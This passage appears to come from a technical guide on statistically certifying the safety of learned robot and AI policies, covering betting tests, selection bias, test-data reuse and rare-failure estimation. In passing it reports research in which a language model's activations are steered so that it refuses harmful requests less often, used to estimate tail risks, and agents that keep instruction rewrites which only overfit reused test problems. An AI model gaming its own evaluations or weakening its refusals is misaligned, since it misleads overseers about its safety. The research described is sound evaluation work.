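*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) uses the same principle to rank robot policies. Ten policies form 45 pairs, and each comparison starts with a share of the allowed error probability. Once a comparison is settled, its share goes to those still open. On real robot data, the method needed up to 50% fewer trials than earlier methods with the same guarantee.

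A weaker alternative is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of unsafe policies among those that pass. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) does this for batches of candidate policies. At a rate of 5%, a hundred accepted policies could include five unsafe ones on average. That is acceptable for deciding which policies to test further, but not if a single unsafe policy could break the robot.

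### Looking after every episode

All of these tests fix the number of episodes in advance, and checking the result before the last episode raises the error probability. Yu (2026), in *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, simulated comparisons between two equally good robot policies, checking the result after every 100 episodes up to a maximum of 1,200. An ordinary test with a nominal error probability of 5% wrongly preferred the new policy 16.1% of the time.

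A confidence sequence avoids this. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a series of confidence intervals, one for each sample size. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every interval in the series contains the true value. *Universal Inference* (2019) states that this guarantee is equivalent to being valid at any stopping time, so the tester can check the results after every episode and stop for any reason.

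One way to construct such a test is to imagine a gambler who bets that the policy is safe. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, after each episode, multiplies it by

$$1 + \lambda\,(p_0 - X),$$

where $p_0$ is the failure rate to rule out, $X$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. If the true failure rate is $p_0$ or more, the game is fair at best, so the gambler's average wealth never exceeds 1. The probability that it *ever* reaches $1/\delta$ is then at most $\delta$. Otherwise, a gambler who stopped on reaching $1/\delta$ would have more than 1 on average. This is Ville's inequality. With $\delta = 0.05$, the policy passes when the wealth reaches 20.

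The largest permitted bet is $\lambda = 1/(1-p_0)$. With this bet, a single failure reduces the wealth to zero. For $p_0 = 0.01$, the wealth reaches the passing threshold of 20 after 299 episodes without a failure, so the zero-failure test is a special case. With half that bet, a failure only halves the wealth. A policy then passes after 595 episodes without a failure, and each failure adds about 139 episodes. A policy with five failures passes after 1,288 episodes, compared with 1,049 for a test of fixed length. A policy with a failure rate of 0.5% eventually passes, after about 1,940 episodes on average. A fixed-length test with 1,940 episodes and 12 failures allowed rejects such a policy 18% of the time.

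The same bet works for average cost if $X$ is the episode cost divided by its maximum and $p_0$ is the cost limit divided by the same maximum. With a limit of 25, a maximum of 500 and $\lambda = 0.8$, the stumbling gait passes after about 130 episodes on average and the falling gait after about 200. The empirical Bernstein bound needed 320 and 550, and Hoeffding's inequality needed 1,665. Checking continuously therefore doesn't have to take extra episodes, provided the bet is a reasonable size. With $\lambda = 0.1$, either gait takes about 1,000 episodes to pass.

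To get a confidence sequence, the tester imagines a gambler for each possible value of $p_0$ and excludes the values whose gamblers' wealth has reached $1/\delta$. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) develops approximate confidence sequences for estimates without an exact bound, such as many doubly robust ones. These rely on large samples, so they are a poor choice when failures are rare.

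In Yu's simulations, a betting test wrongly preferred the new policy 0.3% of the time and detected a true improvement of 8 percentage points 61% of the time. But the sequential tests' error rates rose to between 12% and 50% when each policy's episodes shared a disturbance that did not affect the other policy.

A confidence sequence's error guarantee holds however often the tester checks one candidate, but it covers only that candidate. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) applies a betting test to AI agents that rewrite their own instructions, with a 5% error probability for each proposed change. To cover a whole training run, the tester raises the threshold from 20 (one divided by 5%) to one divided by the candidate's share of $\delta$.

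### The policy that looks safest

Even if every decision to accept or reject a policy is correct, the estimate for the best-looking policy is too good. Suppose 100 policies all make the robot fall in 20% of episodes, and the tester runs each for 100 episodes, so each estimate has a standard error of 4 percentage points. As with a critic's predictions for 100 actions, the lowest estimate is about 2.5 standard errors too low on average. The policy that looks safest therefore appears to fall in only about 10% of episodes.

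With 1,000 policies, the bias would be 3.2 standard errors. Running the chosen policy again on fresh episodes and reporting only the new result corrects this.

Yu describes a case in which an AI system managed the training of a robot policy over 27 rounds, with 100 simulated episodes per evaluation. The best policy had a recorded success rate of 63%, but it succeeded in 56.5% of episodes when run 1,200 times. At this level of noise, the highest score among 27 equally good policies overstates their true success rate by 9.8 points on average, which is more than enough to explain the difference.

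Choosing a policy from its training curve has further problems. Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues point out in *PyDSMC* that the curve includes random exploratory actions and averages over policies that were still changing. They also evaluated the policy separately after every learning step in two benchmark tasks. The policy at the peak of the training curve performed substantially worse than the best one in the separate evaluations. Selection bias probably explains part of that gap too.

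### Reusing test episodes

Suppose the test consists of 299 fixed starting positions in a simulator without random noise, and a policy falls when started from three of them. If the algorithm learns which three, it can correct the policy's behaviour only there. The next candidate then passes, even though its overall failure rate is almost unchanged. Testing each candidate on new starting positions would avoid this problem.

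ZayxShawn measured the effect of reuse on agents solving school mathematics problems. The agents kept any change to their instructions that raised their score on the same 40 problems. When no real improvement was available, they accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and between 72% and 100% of these brought no improvement on 120 fresh problems. The weakest agent lost 4.9 percentage points. With the betting test, the agents accepted almost no changes, but that test also reused the 40 problems, and its proof doesn't cover the influence of earlier results on later proposals.

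Reusing test data is tempting when the data are episodes recorded from a real machine. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) describes Daedalus, an algorithm that adds each new batch of episodes to one growing test set instead of discarding the old ones. The paper argues that the resulting bias is small and that the benefit of a larger test set outweighs it, but its theoretical analysis covers only a version that doesn't reuse episodes.

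The same recorded episodes can safely be used to test several candidates, as long as every candidate so far has failed and the algorithm learns nothing from the tests except that they failed. The test data then cannot influence the next candidate, so dividing $\delta$ among the candidates is enough. Once a candidate passes, the tester needs new data.

Another option is to use a margin wide enough to hold for every policy the algorithm could propose. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proves that a system can keep reusing a validation set if its predictors stay within a class of limited complexity and each new predictor beats the last by such a margin. For a neural network with a million weights, a margin narrow enough to be useful would generally require more than a million validation examples.

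### Spending a fixed number of test episodes

Suppose a team can afford 100,000 test episodes and divides an error probability of 0.05 equally among its tests. The failure rate that a test without failures can rule out depends on how many tests there are:

| Number of tests | Episodes per test | Failure rate ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000, one per update | 100 | 9.4% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.76% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.053% |

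Testing every update makes sense only if every updated policy runs where it can do harm. Even then, updating less often is usually better, so that each policy gets a proper test and runs long enough afterwards to justify that test. If training takes place in simulation, the team needs to test only the checkpoints, or saved policies, that will run outside the simulation.

The team should also run more test episodes when it is unclear whether a policy is safe. A betting test does this automatically, because a very safe policy passes early and the tester can drop a very dangerous one after a few failures. The team can also test more often when the recent failure rate in training approaches the limit. That rate is biased, but the bias does no harm if the team uses the rate only to decide when to test and runs the test on fresh episodes.

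Strict tests can lead to choosing a worse policy. Yu compared ways of choosing among eight checkpoints from one training run. The last checkpoint succeeded 60% of the time on tasks not used for the selection. The strictest rule made almost no false promotions, but the policies it chose averaged only 50%. Performance kept improving during this run, which favours taking the last checkpoint. The result would probably be different in a run that gets worse towards the end.

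### Evaluation stages inside training

Tests during training can also guide what the agent practises. Deep statistical model checking runs a neural-network policy many times in a simulator and estimates a chosen property, such as the probability of reaching a goal, with a stated margin of error and a stated probability that the estimate falls outside it. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* (2023) inserts this procedure into training. In a racing game on a grid, the agent must steer a car to the finish without hitting a wall, although its attempts to accelerate or brake sometimes fail. It trains for 10,000 episodes and then for ten blocks of 10,000 episodes each, with an evaluation stage before each block.

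Each stage estimates how well the policy does from every square on the map. One version then starts more training episodes from the squares with poor results. Another doesn't change where episodes start, but replays more of the experience that began on those poor squares. With standard deep Q-learning as the base algorithm, the variation in performance between squares fell by up to about 40%, and average performance rose slightly. The probability of reaching the goal improved on two maps but not on the third, which was simpler. These results come from the best of several training runs, so they are subject to selection bias.

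At each stage, the estimates have a 5% error probability *per square*, so on a map with 200 squares, an average of up to ten estimates could be outside the margin. This matters less than in an acceptance test, because a wrong estimate only makes the agent practise in the wrong place.

The method needs many possible starting states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement by storing states the agent has visited and restarting episodes from those where it does much worse than the best result seen nearby. In one example, the agent reached the goal with probability 0.74, compared with 0.5 for standard deep Q-learning and 0.65 for an exploration method that also restarts from stored states. The margin of error allowed on this probability is 0.05 during training and 0.01 at the end. With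 Hoeffding's inequality, these margins would require 738 and 18,445 episodes per state, respectively. Because this approach deliberately sends the agent back to dangerous states, it should be used in a simulator.

Gros and colleagues' *PyDSMC* software can run such evaluations on most standard simulated tasks, but it uses normal approximations by default. In one evaluation, it stopped after 1,000 episodes and reported a collision probability of 0.0, with an interval from 0.0 to 0.0. The zero-failure rule would put the upper bound at 0.3%. The software also includes exact methods, which are the better choice for safety tests.

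### A protocol for one training run

The protocol below is for a walking robot that learns in simulation while the real machine runs the latest accepted policy. The failure rate must be below 1%, with an error probability of 5% for the whole run. The budget is 42,000 simulated episodes for up to 21 tests, plus 10,000 for a final measurement.

1. Test a hand-coded gait. If it passes, it becomes the fallback policy. If it doesn't, the real robot stays switched off until some policy passes.
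2. Train in simulation and save a checkpoint every 100 updates, up to 20 checkpoints. Skip the test for any checkpoint whose recent failure rate in training is above 2%.
3. Test each remaining checkpoint on fresh episodes with the half-size bet. After $j$ rejections, a candidate passes when the wealth reaches $\pi^2(j+1)^2/(6\delta)$. This threshold is 33 at first, 132 after one rejection and 296 after two.
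4. Reject a candidate once it can no longer reach the threshold within 2,000 episodes. Before any rejections, this happens at the tenth failure.
5. If the checkpoint passes, run it on the robot and make it the new fallback. If it fails, keep the current policy and continue training.
6. Stop after 20 checkpoints or five rejections in a row. Choose the accepted policy with the highest reward and run it for 10,000 fresh episodes to estimate its failure rate.

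The start of a run might look like this:

| Candidate | Threshold | Failures | Result | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded gait | 33 | 0 | Accepted | 694 |
| Checkpoint 1 | 33 | 2 | Accepted | 971 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 33 | 10 | Rejected | 230 |
| Checkpoint 3 | 132 | 1 | Accepted | 1,108 |

With probability at least 95%, *every* accepted policy has a simulated failure rate below 1%, so the team can choose among them by reward without another correction. The team still needs the final 10,000 episodes for an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, because a test that stops as soon as the results look good tends to underestimate it. The interval around that estimate has its own error probability.

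A policy with a failure rate of 0.1% is almost certain to pass before any rejections and has at least a 94% chance of passing after four rejections. At a failure rate of 0.5%, the chance of passing is at least 45% before any rejections and falls with each one. A team that expects policies with failure rates near 0.5% should allow more than 2,000 episodes per test.

The fixed limit in the protocol above prevents a gradual decline, because wrongly accepting a gait leaves the 1% limit unchanged for every later checkpoint. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) also keeps the current policy unless a candidate passes, but the candidate has to beat the current policy's estimated performance instead of a fixed limit. If a worse policy passes by chance, the next candidate has a lower standard to meet.

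## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the sample

Testing a policy against a failure limit of 1% takes a few hundred episodes, but a limit of one in a million takes 3 million. Even much looser limits can take too many episodes to test. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand, using just under 300,000 episodes. Afterwards it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who ran 300,000 episodes, about as many as training used, would still have a 6.5% chance of seeing no falls.

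When ordinary episodes are too few to show a failure, the tester has to learn more from each one. The tester can choose conditions in which failure is more likely, work towards a failure in stages, or measure how close each episode came to failing and extrapolate.

### Choosing dangerous conditions

The importance weights in the section on old data correct for a difference between two policies. Here the policy stays the same and the tester changes the conditions the policy faces, such as the floor, the starting pose or the traffic. If a condition $x$ has probability $P(x)$ in normal use and $q(x)$ in the test, each failure in that condition has a weight of $P(x)/q(x)$.

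Suppose one floor in a thousand is oily, and a robot falls in 1% of episodes on oily floors and never on dry ones. Its failure rate is one in 100,000 episodes. The tester runs 10,000 simulated episodes, half of them on oily floors, and sees about 50 falls. Each fall has a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$, so the estimate is $50\times0.002/10{,}000$, or one in 100,000. Its relative error is about 14%. Plain sampling would need 5 million episodes to be as accurate.

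This works because the tester knew that oil was the danger. Suppose the robot also falls once in 100,000 episodes on dry floors, which doubles its true failure rate. There is a 95% chance that the robot never falls in the 5,000 dry episodes, in which case the estimate is half the true rate. If a dry fall does occur, its weight of about 2 makes the estimate ten times too high.

### The cross-entropy method

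Usually the tester doesn't know which conditions are dangerous. The ideal test would draw only conditions that lead to failure, in proportion to how often they normally occur, but that requires knowing the answer already. The cross-entropy method approaches this ideal in rounds:

1. Draw conditions from the current test distribution and run the policy in each.
2. Rank the runs by a safety score and select the most dangerous 1%.
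3. Weight the selected runs by how likely their conditions are in normal use, and shift the test distribution towards them.
4. Repeat, then estimate the failure rate from a new weighted sample.

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied this to a self-driving car on a simulated highway with five other vehicles. The safety score was the shortest time to collision during a run. The method learned to generate runs in which the other vehicles boxed the car in and those behind it drove 20% faster. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous situations as plain sampling, depending on the driving policy and on how rare the event was.

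The search for a good test distribution also uses simulations. For a policy that drove without a camera, the search took 100 rounds of 5,000 simulations. A further 100,000 simulations then estimated the probability of an event, about 12 in a million, with a standard error of 8.9 in a million. Plain sampling with all 600,000 simulations would have given a standard error of about 4.5 in a million, so searching first gave a less precise estimate than plain sampling would have. For a second policy, which used camera images, the search needed only 20 rounds of 1,000 simulations, and the final standard error was between half and two thirds of what plain sampling would have given with the same total number of simulations.

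The cross-entropy method also needs a score that measures how dangerous each episode was. If the only signal is whether the robot fell, and it falls once in 110,000 episodes, a typical round of 5,000 episodes contains no falls, so the "most dangerous 1%" is an arbitrary selection. Uesato and colleagues therefore looked for another source of failures.

### Learning from the failures of weaker agents

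An agent fails much more often early in training than later. Uesato and colleagues used these early failures to train a neural network, the failure predictor, to estimate the probability $f(x)$ that an episode with starting condition $x$ ends in failure. The network also receives the stage of training as an input, so it can learn how the risk changes as the agent improves. Training the predictor requires no new episodes because it uses those already run to train the agent.

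To find a failure quickly, the tester draws many starting conditions, runs the agent only in the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. To estimate the failure rate, the tester draws a condition $x$, accepts it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $f(x)$ is the predicted probability of failure, and runs the agent only in accepted conditions. The tester weights each failure in proportion to $1/\sqrt{f(x)}$. The square root gives the lowest variance because the same starting condition sometimes leads to failure and sometimes doesn't. With this rule, a condition with a hundred times the predicted risk of another is only ten times as likely to be accepted.

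They tested this in two simulated domains. In one, an agent drove a car on randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, a humanoid started in random standing poses and failed if it fell.

| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, plain sampling | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the rate within a factor of 3, plain sampling | 11,000 | 510,000 |
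| To estimate the rate within a factor of 3, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five agents. Finding a failure took 198 times fewer episodes for driving and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid, while estimating the failure rate took only 14 and 34 times fewer. One especially bad pose is enough to find a failure, but estimating the rate accurately requires samples of every kind of failure that contributes to it.

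A simpler method was to rerun the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. This often worked well, but it found no failures for one humanoid, because the agent had learned to handle those poses, though it still fell from others.

The predictor also helped to choose between agents. Of 50 humanoid agents saved during training, 36 never fell under plain sampling, so plain sampling couldn't rank those 36. The agent chosen using the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using plain sampling.

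If the predictor overstates every risk by the same factor, the factor cancels and the estimate is unaffected. If it predicts too low a risk for some conditions, the tester rarely runs them, and small samples usually underestimate the failure rate, as with the dry floors. If it predicts a risk of exactly zero, the tester never runs those conditions, and no weight can make up for their absence, just as with an action missing from old data.

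Uesato and colleagues reduce this danger in the humanoid task by using a predictor that assigns higher risks to poses unlike those in its training data. They also suggest running plain sampling in parallel and using the plain estimate if it is based on several failures, so that testing takes at most twice as many episodes as plain sampling alone. But their method depends on the final agent failing in ways related to the failures of earlier agents. They could confirm this for the humanoid because they had 20 million episodes of plain sampling to compare with, which a tester who needed the method would not have.

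### Making a language model less safe on purpose

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample from an altered copy of a language model instead of changing the conditions. They make the copy less likely to refuse harmful requests by adding a vector to its internal activations, then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. To keep the weights manageable, they mix the altered model with the original or switch back to the original after the first few words. They use the cross-entropy method to choose the strength of the alteration and the other settings.

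Rare failures are easy to miss. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests harmfully when it gave its single most likely answer to each. With 10,000 random answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. The weighted estimates needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match those from plain sampling, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. At that level, however, the plain estimates used for comparison rest on about one harmful answer per request, so the comparison is rough.

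### Splitting a rare failure into stages

Multilevel splitting divides one very unlikely event into several moderately unlikely ones. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) applies the method to neural networks and traces it to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951.

For the walking robot, the score could be the lowest height of its base during an episode. The tester runs 1,000 simulated episodes and keeps the 100 in which the base dipped lowest. The next step is to copy these episodes, change their conditions slightly, and run them again. The tester keeps a changed version only if the robot still dips at least as low as the threshold for this stage, and otherwise keeps the earlier version. This produces 1,000 episodes that all belong to the worst tenth. The lowest 100 of these represent the worst hundredth of all episodes, and so on. If a fall is a one-in-a-million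 event, the tester reaches it after six stages:

$$p = \prod_{k=1}^{6}\Pr(\text{stage } k \mid \text{stage } k-1) = 0.1^6 = 0.000001 .$$

Each stage estimates a probability of 0.1 from 1,000 episodes, which has a squared relative error of $0.9/(0.1\times 1000) = 0.009$. If the stages are independent, their squared errors approximately add up, so the relative error of the product is

$$\sqrt{6\times 0.009} \approx 23\% .$$

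Plain sampling has a squared relative error of about $1/(np)$. For the same accuracy it needs $n = 1/(0.000001\times 0.054)$, or about 19 million episodes, instead of 6,000.

| Failure rate | Stages | Episodes with splitting | Relative error | Plain episodes for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 2,000 | 13% | 5,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 4,000 | 19% | 278,000 |
| 1 in a million | 6 | 6,000 | 23% | 19 million |
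| 1 in a billion | 9 | 9,000 | 28% | 12 billion |

These figures assume that the episodes in each stage are independent draws from the right distribution. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, prove that the estimate is unbiased under such conditions, even though the thresholds depend on the episodes. In practice, each stage starts from only 100 episodes, and the altered copies resemble the originals, so they are not independent. If 1,000 episodes in the later stages gave only as much information as 250 independent ones, the relative error would be 43% instead of 23%.

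In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) used splitting to test OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, in ten-second highway simulations. They counted a run as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds, which happened in about one run in 10,000, or once every 1,250 miles. At this threshold, splitting reduced the variance by a factor of up to 10 compared with plain sampling, far less than the factor of about 70 in the table. For events more common than one in a thousand, plain sampling was more efficient.

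They then trained a generative model on the failures that splitting had found and used it for importance sampling. The variance was about 100 times lower than with plain sampling, counting the computation used in both steps. The failures fell into four clusters, which differed in the weather and in how fast the vehicles approached each other. In some failures, direct sunlight blinded the camera. The vision system correctly assigned high uncertainty to the position of the car ahead, but the planning system used this uncertainty poorly and accelerated into the car. Testing either system alone would not have revealed the problem.

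*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to estimate how often language models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, the longest tenth of answers to the paper's prompts had at least 878 tokens (pieces of words). The cutoff for the longest tenth rose to 1,719 tokens at the next stage and 8,118 at the one after. About a third of the final set reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of an answer that long is $0.1^3\times0.335$, or about one in 3,000. The estimate used 3,700 answers.

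In four cases where Eshra and colleagues also used plain sampling, the average of five splitting runs was within plain sampling's 95% interval. But the prompts are strings of tokens generated from another model's vocabulary, and using a different source model can change the estimate by a factor of up to about 100. They therefore present their results as comparisons under a fixed set of conditions, not as rates to expect in normal use.

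### Extrapolating from the highest scores

Splitting and importance sampling both work by causing failures, which may be unacceptable outside a simulator. Extrapolation needs only a record of how close ordinary episodes came to failing.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure, for each query, the probability $r$ that the model gives a certain harmful answer. This can be one in a million even if the model never gives that answer in the test. They convert it to a score,

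$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln r),$$

and take the ten highest scores from the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries above a score is close to a straight line in the tail:

$$\ln \Pr(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b .$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten points. The score that one query in $n$ exceeds is then $-(\ln n + b)/a$. (The paper prints a minus sign before $b$ in this last formula, which doesn't follow from its earlier lines.)

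Suppose one query in 100 has an $r$ above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has an $r$ above $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. On a straight line, it shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The forecast is that one query in 100,000 has an $r$ above $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7%. A test of 1,000 queries would probably have shown no harmful answers.

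Jones and colleagues tested this on queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances, with four Claude models. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest $r$ among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest $r$ among 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

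The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The forecasts also have no confidence bound. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most about three orders of magnitude, and they did not test what happens if the queries after release differ in kind from those in the test.

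### When the tail changes shape

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, split the error of this forecast into parts. One is noise from having only a few top scores, which tends to make the forecast slightly too high. Another comes from curvature in the tail, which can make the forecast too high or too low. A third appears when the test happens to lack a rare, dangerous kind of input, and it always makes the forecast too low. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast underestimated the highest probability of an offensive first word for all eleven language models they tried.

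They also apply the method to reinforcement learning, in a grid world where an agent must reach a goal. About 0.15% of the layouts contain many traps and the rest have none. A test of 96 layouts has an 87% chance of including no traps, in which case the line describes only the agent's results on harmless layouts. About three of the 1,920 later layouts have traps, and the agent's worst results come from those.

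Their remedy is to train the agent further to minimise the forecast's error, rather than change the forecast. During this training, they block the direct effect of any change that would make the forecast more accurate by raising a risk score. In the grid world, this reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as training for more reward (15). When they also corrected each forecast for its average error on the training layouts, the factors were 52 for their method and 26 for reward training. The agent's worst loss of reward fell by more than two thirds. But the training sets have to be large enough to contain the trap layouts, so the method makes rare dangers predictable only if they are already known.

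### Two barrier certificates and the gap between them

*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) uses the uncertainty in a safety estimate to decide where the agent should train next. A barrier certificate is a function that marks out a region of states from which the policy is expected to stay safe. Prashant and Easwaran build two from the same 1,000 recorded episodes. The strict one starts with the initial states and grows outward through states from safe episodes, while the lenient one starts with nearly all states and shrinks inward. Each gives a bound on the probability that the policy breaks the safety constraint, and the true value lies between the two bounds.

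States inside the lenient region but outside the strict one are "tentatively unsafe". A neural network that has learned to compress images of the environment generates more states like these. The agent then trains further, starting from initial states whose episodes pass through such states.

| | Bracket before | After more ordinary training | After training in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 0.11 to 0.41 | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.09 to 0.18 |
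| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 0.21 to 0.48 | 0.21 to 0.43 | 0.10 to 0.15 |

The best competing method trains on increasingly difficult disturbances. It reached 0.09 to 0.24 on Ant and 0.10 to 0.19 on CartPole, with about the same reward. Choosing training states from the gap therefore seems to help, though the margin over this method is small.

The certificates are less impressive as a way to measure the failure rate. The brackets use an error probability of 0.001, and the first Ant bracket is 0.30 wide. With 1,000 episodes and the same error probability, a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval is never wider than about 0.11. The method also can't bound rare failures tightly with so few episodes, because its formula adds a penalty for every adjustable number in the certificate. With 33 such numbers, for example, the bound would be 5.3% even if no episode broke the constraint, compared with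 0.7% from the zero-failure rule. The certificates' advantage is that they show which states to practise.

### Kinds of failure that nobody expected

Suppose the walking robot stumbles and falls once in a million episodes, and its motor controller also shuts down without warning once in 100,000. The true failure rate is then 11 in a million. Splitting by the height of the base works for the falls because a bad stumble is a step towards a fall, but no such steps lead to a shutdown. There is a 94% chance that 6,000 episodes include no shutdown, in which case the tester reports a failure rate of about one in a million with a relative error of 23%. Running more episodes in each stage would reduce the reported error, but the estimate would stay eleven times too low until an episode happened to include a shutdown.

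The other methods can miss the shutdown too. A failure predictor doesn't learn about it if the controller never shut down during training. The scores used in extrapolation measure how close the robot came to stumbling, so they don't reflect the risk of a shutdown. Barrier certificate methods generate new states that look like known ones, and a robot about to lose power looks the same as one that isn't.

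Uesato and colleagues defend their approach by pointing out that plain sampling has little chance of revealing any failure on a practical budget. Here too, 6,000 ordinary episodes would probably miss both kinds of failure. If they did, the zero-failure rule would still put the failure rate below 0.05% at 95% confidence. Although this bound is 45 times the true rate, it is correct and covers every kind of failure that can happen in the simulator. The splitting estimate is far more precise but covers only failures that the score guides the sampling toward.

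A tester can therefore use part of the budget for ordinary episodes, to support the safety claim, and the rest for the other methods, to look for failures and compare known risks. Repeating the splitting with other scores, such as motor temperature or battery voltage, might also reveal the shutdown, but only if someone thinks of a score that gives some warning of it.

Like any test in simulation, these methods also depend on how well the simulator matches reality. If heavy rain is twice as common on the road as in the simulation, the estimated rate of crashes in heavy rain will be half the true rate. Norden and colleagues note that their simulator had no radar, although most cars with OpenPilot use it, so real cars might avoid some of the simulated crashes. The simulator also left out the system that switches OpenPilot off when the driver looks away.

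## Checking an estimate against what happens

Safety estimates from samples assume that the test episodes resemble the episodes in use, that the cost signal marks the real harms, and that the policy behaves the same way in the test as in use. Running more test episodes makes an estimate more precise, but it doesn't make these assumptions true. For example, a simulator that leaves out a car's radar gives the wrong crash rate for real cars, however long it runs. To find out whether the assumptions hold, someone has to keep comparing the estimate with what happens in use.

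### When to withdraw an estimate

Suppose a test has put a robot's failure rate at 1% or less, and 12 of its first 500 episodes in use end in a fall. At a failure rate of exactly 1%, the average would be five falls, and the probability of 12 or more is

$$\sum_{k=12}^{500}\binom{500}{k}\,0.01^k\,0.99^{500-k} \approx 0.005 .$$

The probability is even smaller at any lower failure rate, so the team should withdraw the estimate and go back to the previous policy. The 12 falls also provide a new estimate of the failure rate. The Clopper-Pearson method gives a lower bound of 1.4% and a separate upper bound of 3.9%, each at 95% confidence.

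The team has to choose the threshold before the episodes start. If the robot's true failure rate is within the claimed limit of 1%, a threshold of 12 falls in 500 episodes causes a false alarm at most about once in 200 times. But the check misses many wrong estimates. A robot with a failure rate of 2% reaches 12 falls only 30% of the time, and one with a rate of 3% does so 82% of the time. Fewer than 12 falls in the first 500 episodes is therefore weak evidence that the estimate was right.

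The team can monitor the robot continuously by reversing the betting test and betting against the claim. The gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.99 after each failure and by 0.99 after every other episode, and an alarm goes off if it reaches 20. If the claim is correct, the chance of ever getting an alarm is at most 5%. Twelve falls in 500 episodes bring the wealth to about 29, enough to set off the alarm. On average, the alarm goes off after about 300 episodes if the robot's failure rate is 3%, and after about 850 if it is 2%.

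If an alarm goes off, the policy may have passed the original test by chance, which the test's error probability allows for, or one of the three assumptions may be false. Running the policy again under the original test conditions helps narrow down the cause. If it still passes, the conditions in use probably differ from those in the test.

The same comparison works for a cost critic, which tends to underestimate the cost of the actions an algorithm picks. If the critic predicts a failure probability of about 3% for a group of episodes, about 3% of them should fail.

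### Cost in simulation and on hardware

As, Qu and colleagues (*SPiDR*, 2025) compared cost in simulation with cost on two real machines, a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. They trained one set of policies with domain randomisation, a common technique that varies the simulator's physical properties so that the policy learns to cope with the variation. These policies met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both machines.

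They also prove a bound on the discounted real cost:

$$\text{real cost} \ \le\ \text{average simulated cost} + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\times\text{average mismatch}.$$

The mismatch is the distance between the next state in the simulator and in reality, and $L$ is the most the expected future cost can change per unit of distance. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a mismatch that changes the future cost by 0.1 at each step adds 9.9 to the bound. Small errors in the simulator can therefore account for a large part of a cost limit of 25.

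Nobody can measure the mismatch without real data, so SPiDR estimates it from how much several versions of the simulator differ in their predictions of the next state, and adds a multiple of that difference to the cost during training. The resulting policies stayed within the limit on both machines, and the four-legged robot never fell. But each policy had only five trials on the car or ten on the robot, and ten trials without a fall show only that the fall rate is below 26%, at 95% confidence. The simulator versions can also share an error that comparing them would not reveal, so SPiDR's safety proof, like SBSRL's, has to assume a bound on the mismatch.

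Another approach is to test each candidate on real data before adopting it. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) does this for policies trained in simulation. Its method, Dejavu, met the safety requirement in all three benchmark environments, with 20 training runs in each, and earned more reward than the other safe methods. Unlike SPiDR, it doesn't need a penalty tuned to each real environment. However, a larger gap between simulator and reality can bring the candidate's real behavior closer to the safety limit, and the test then needs more real data.

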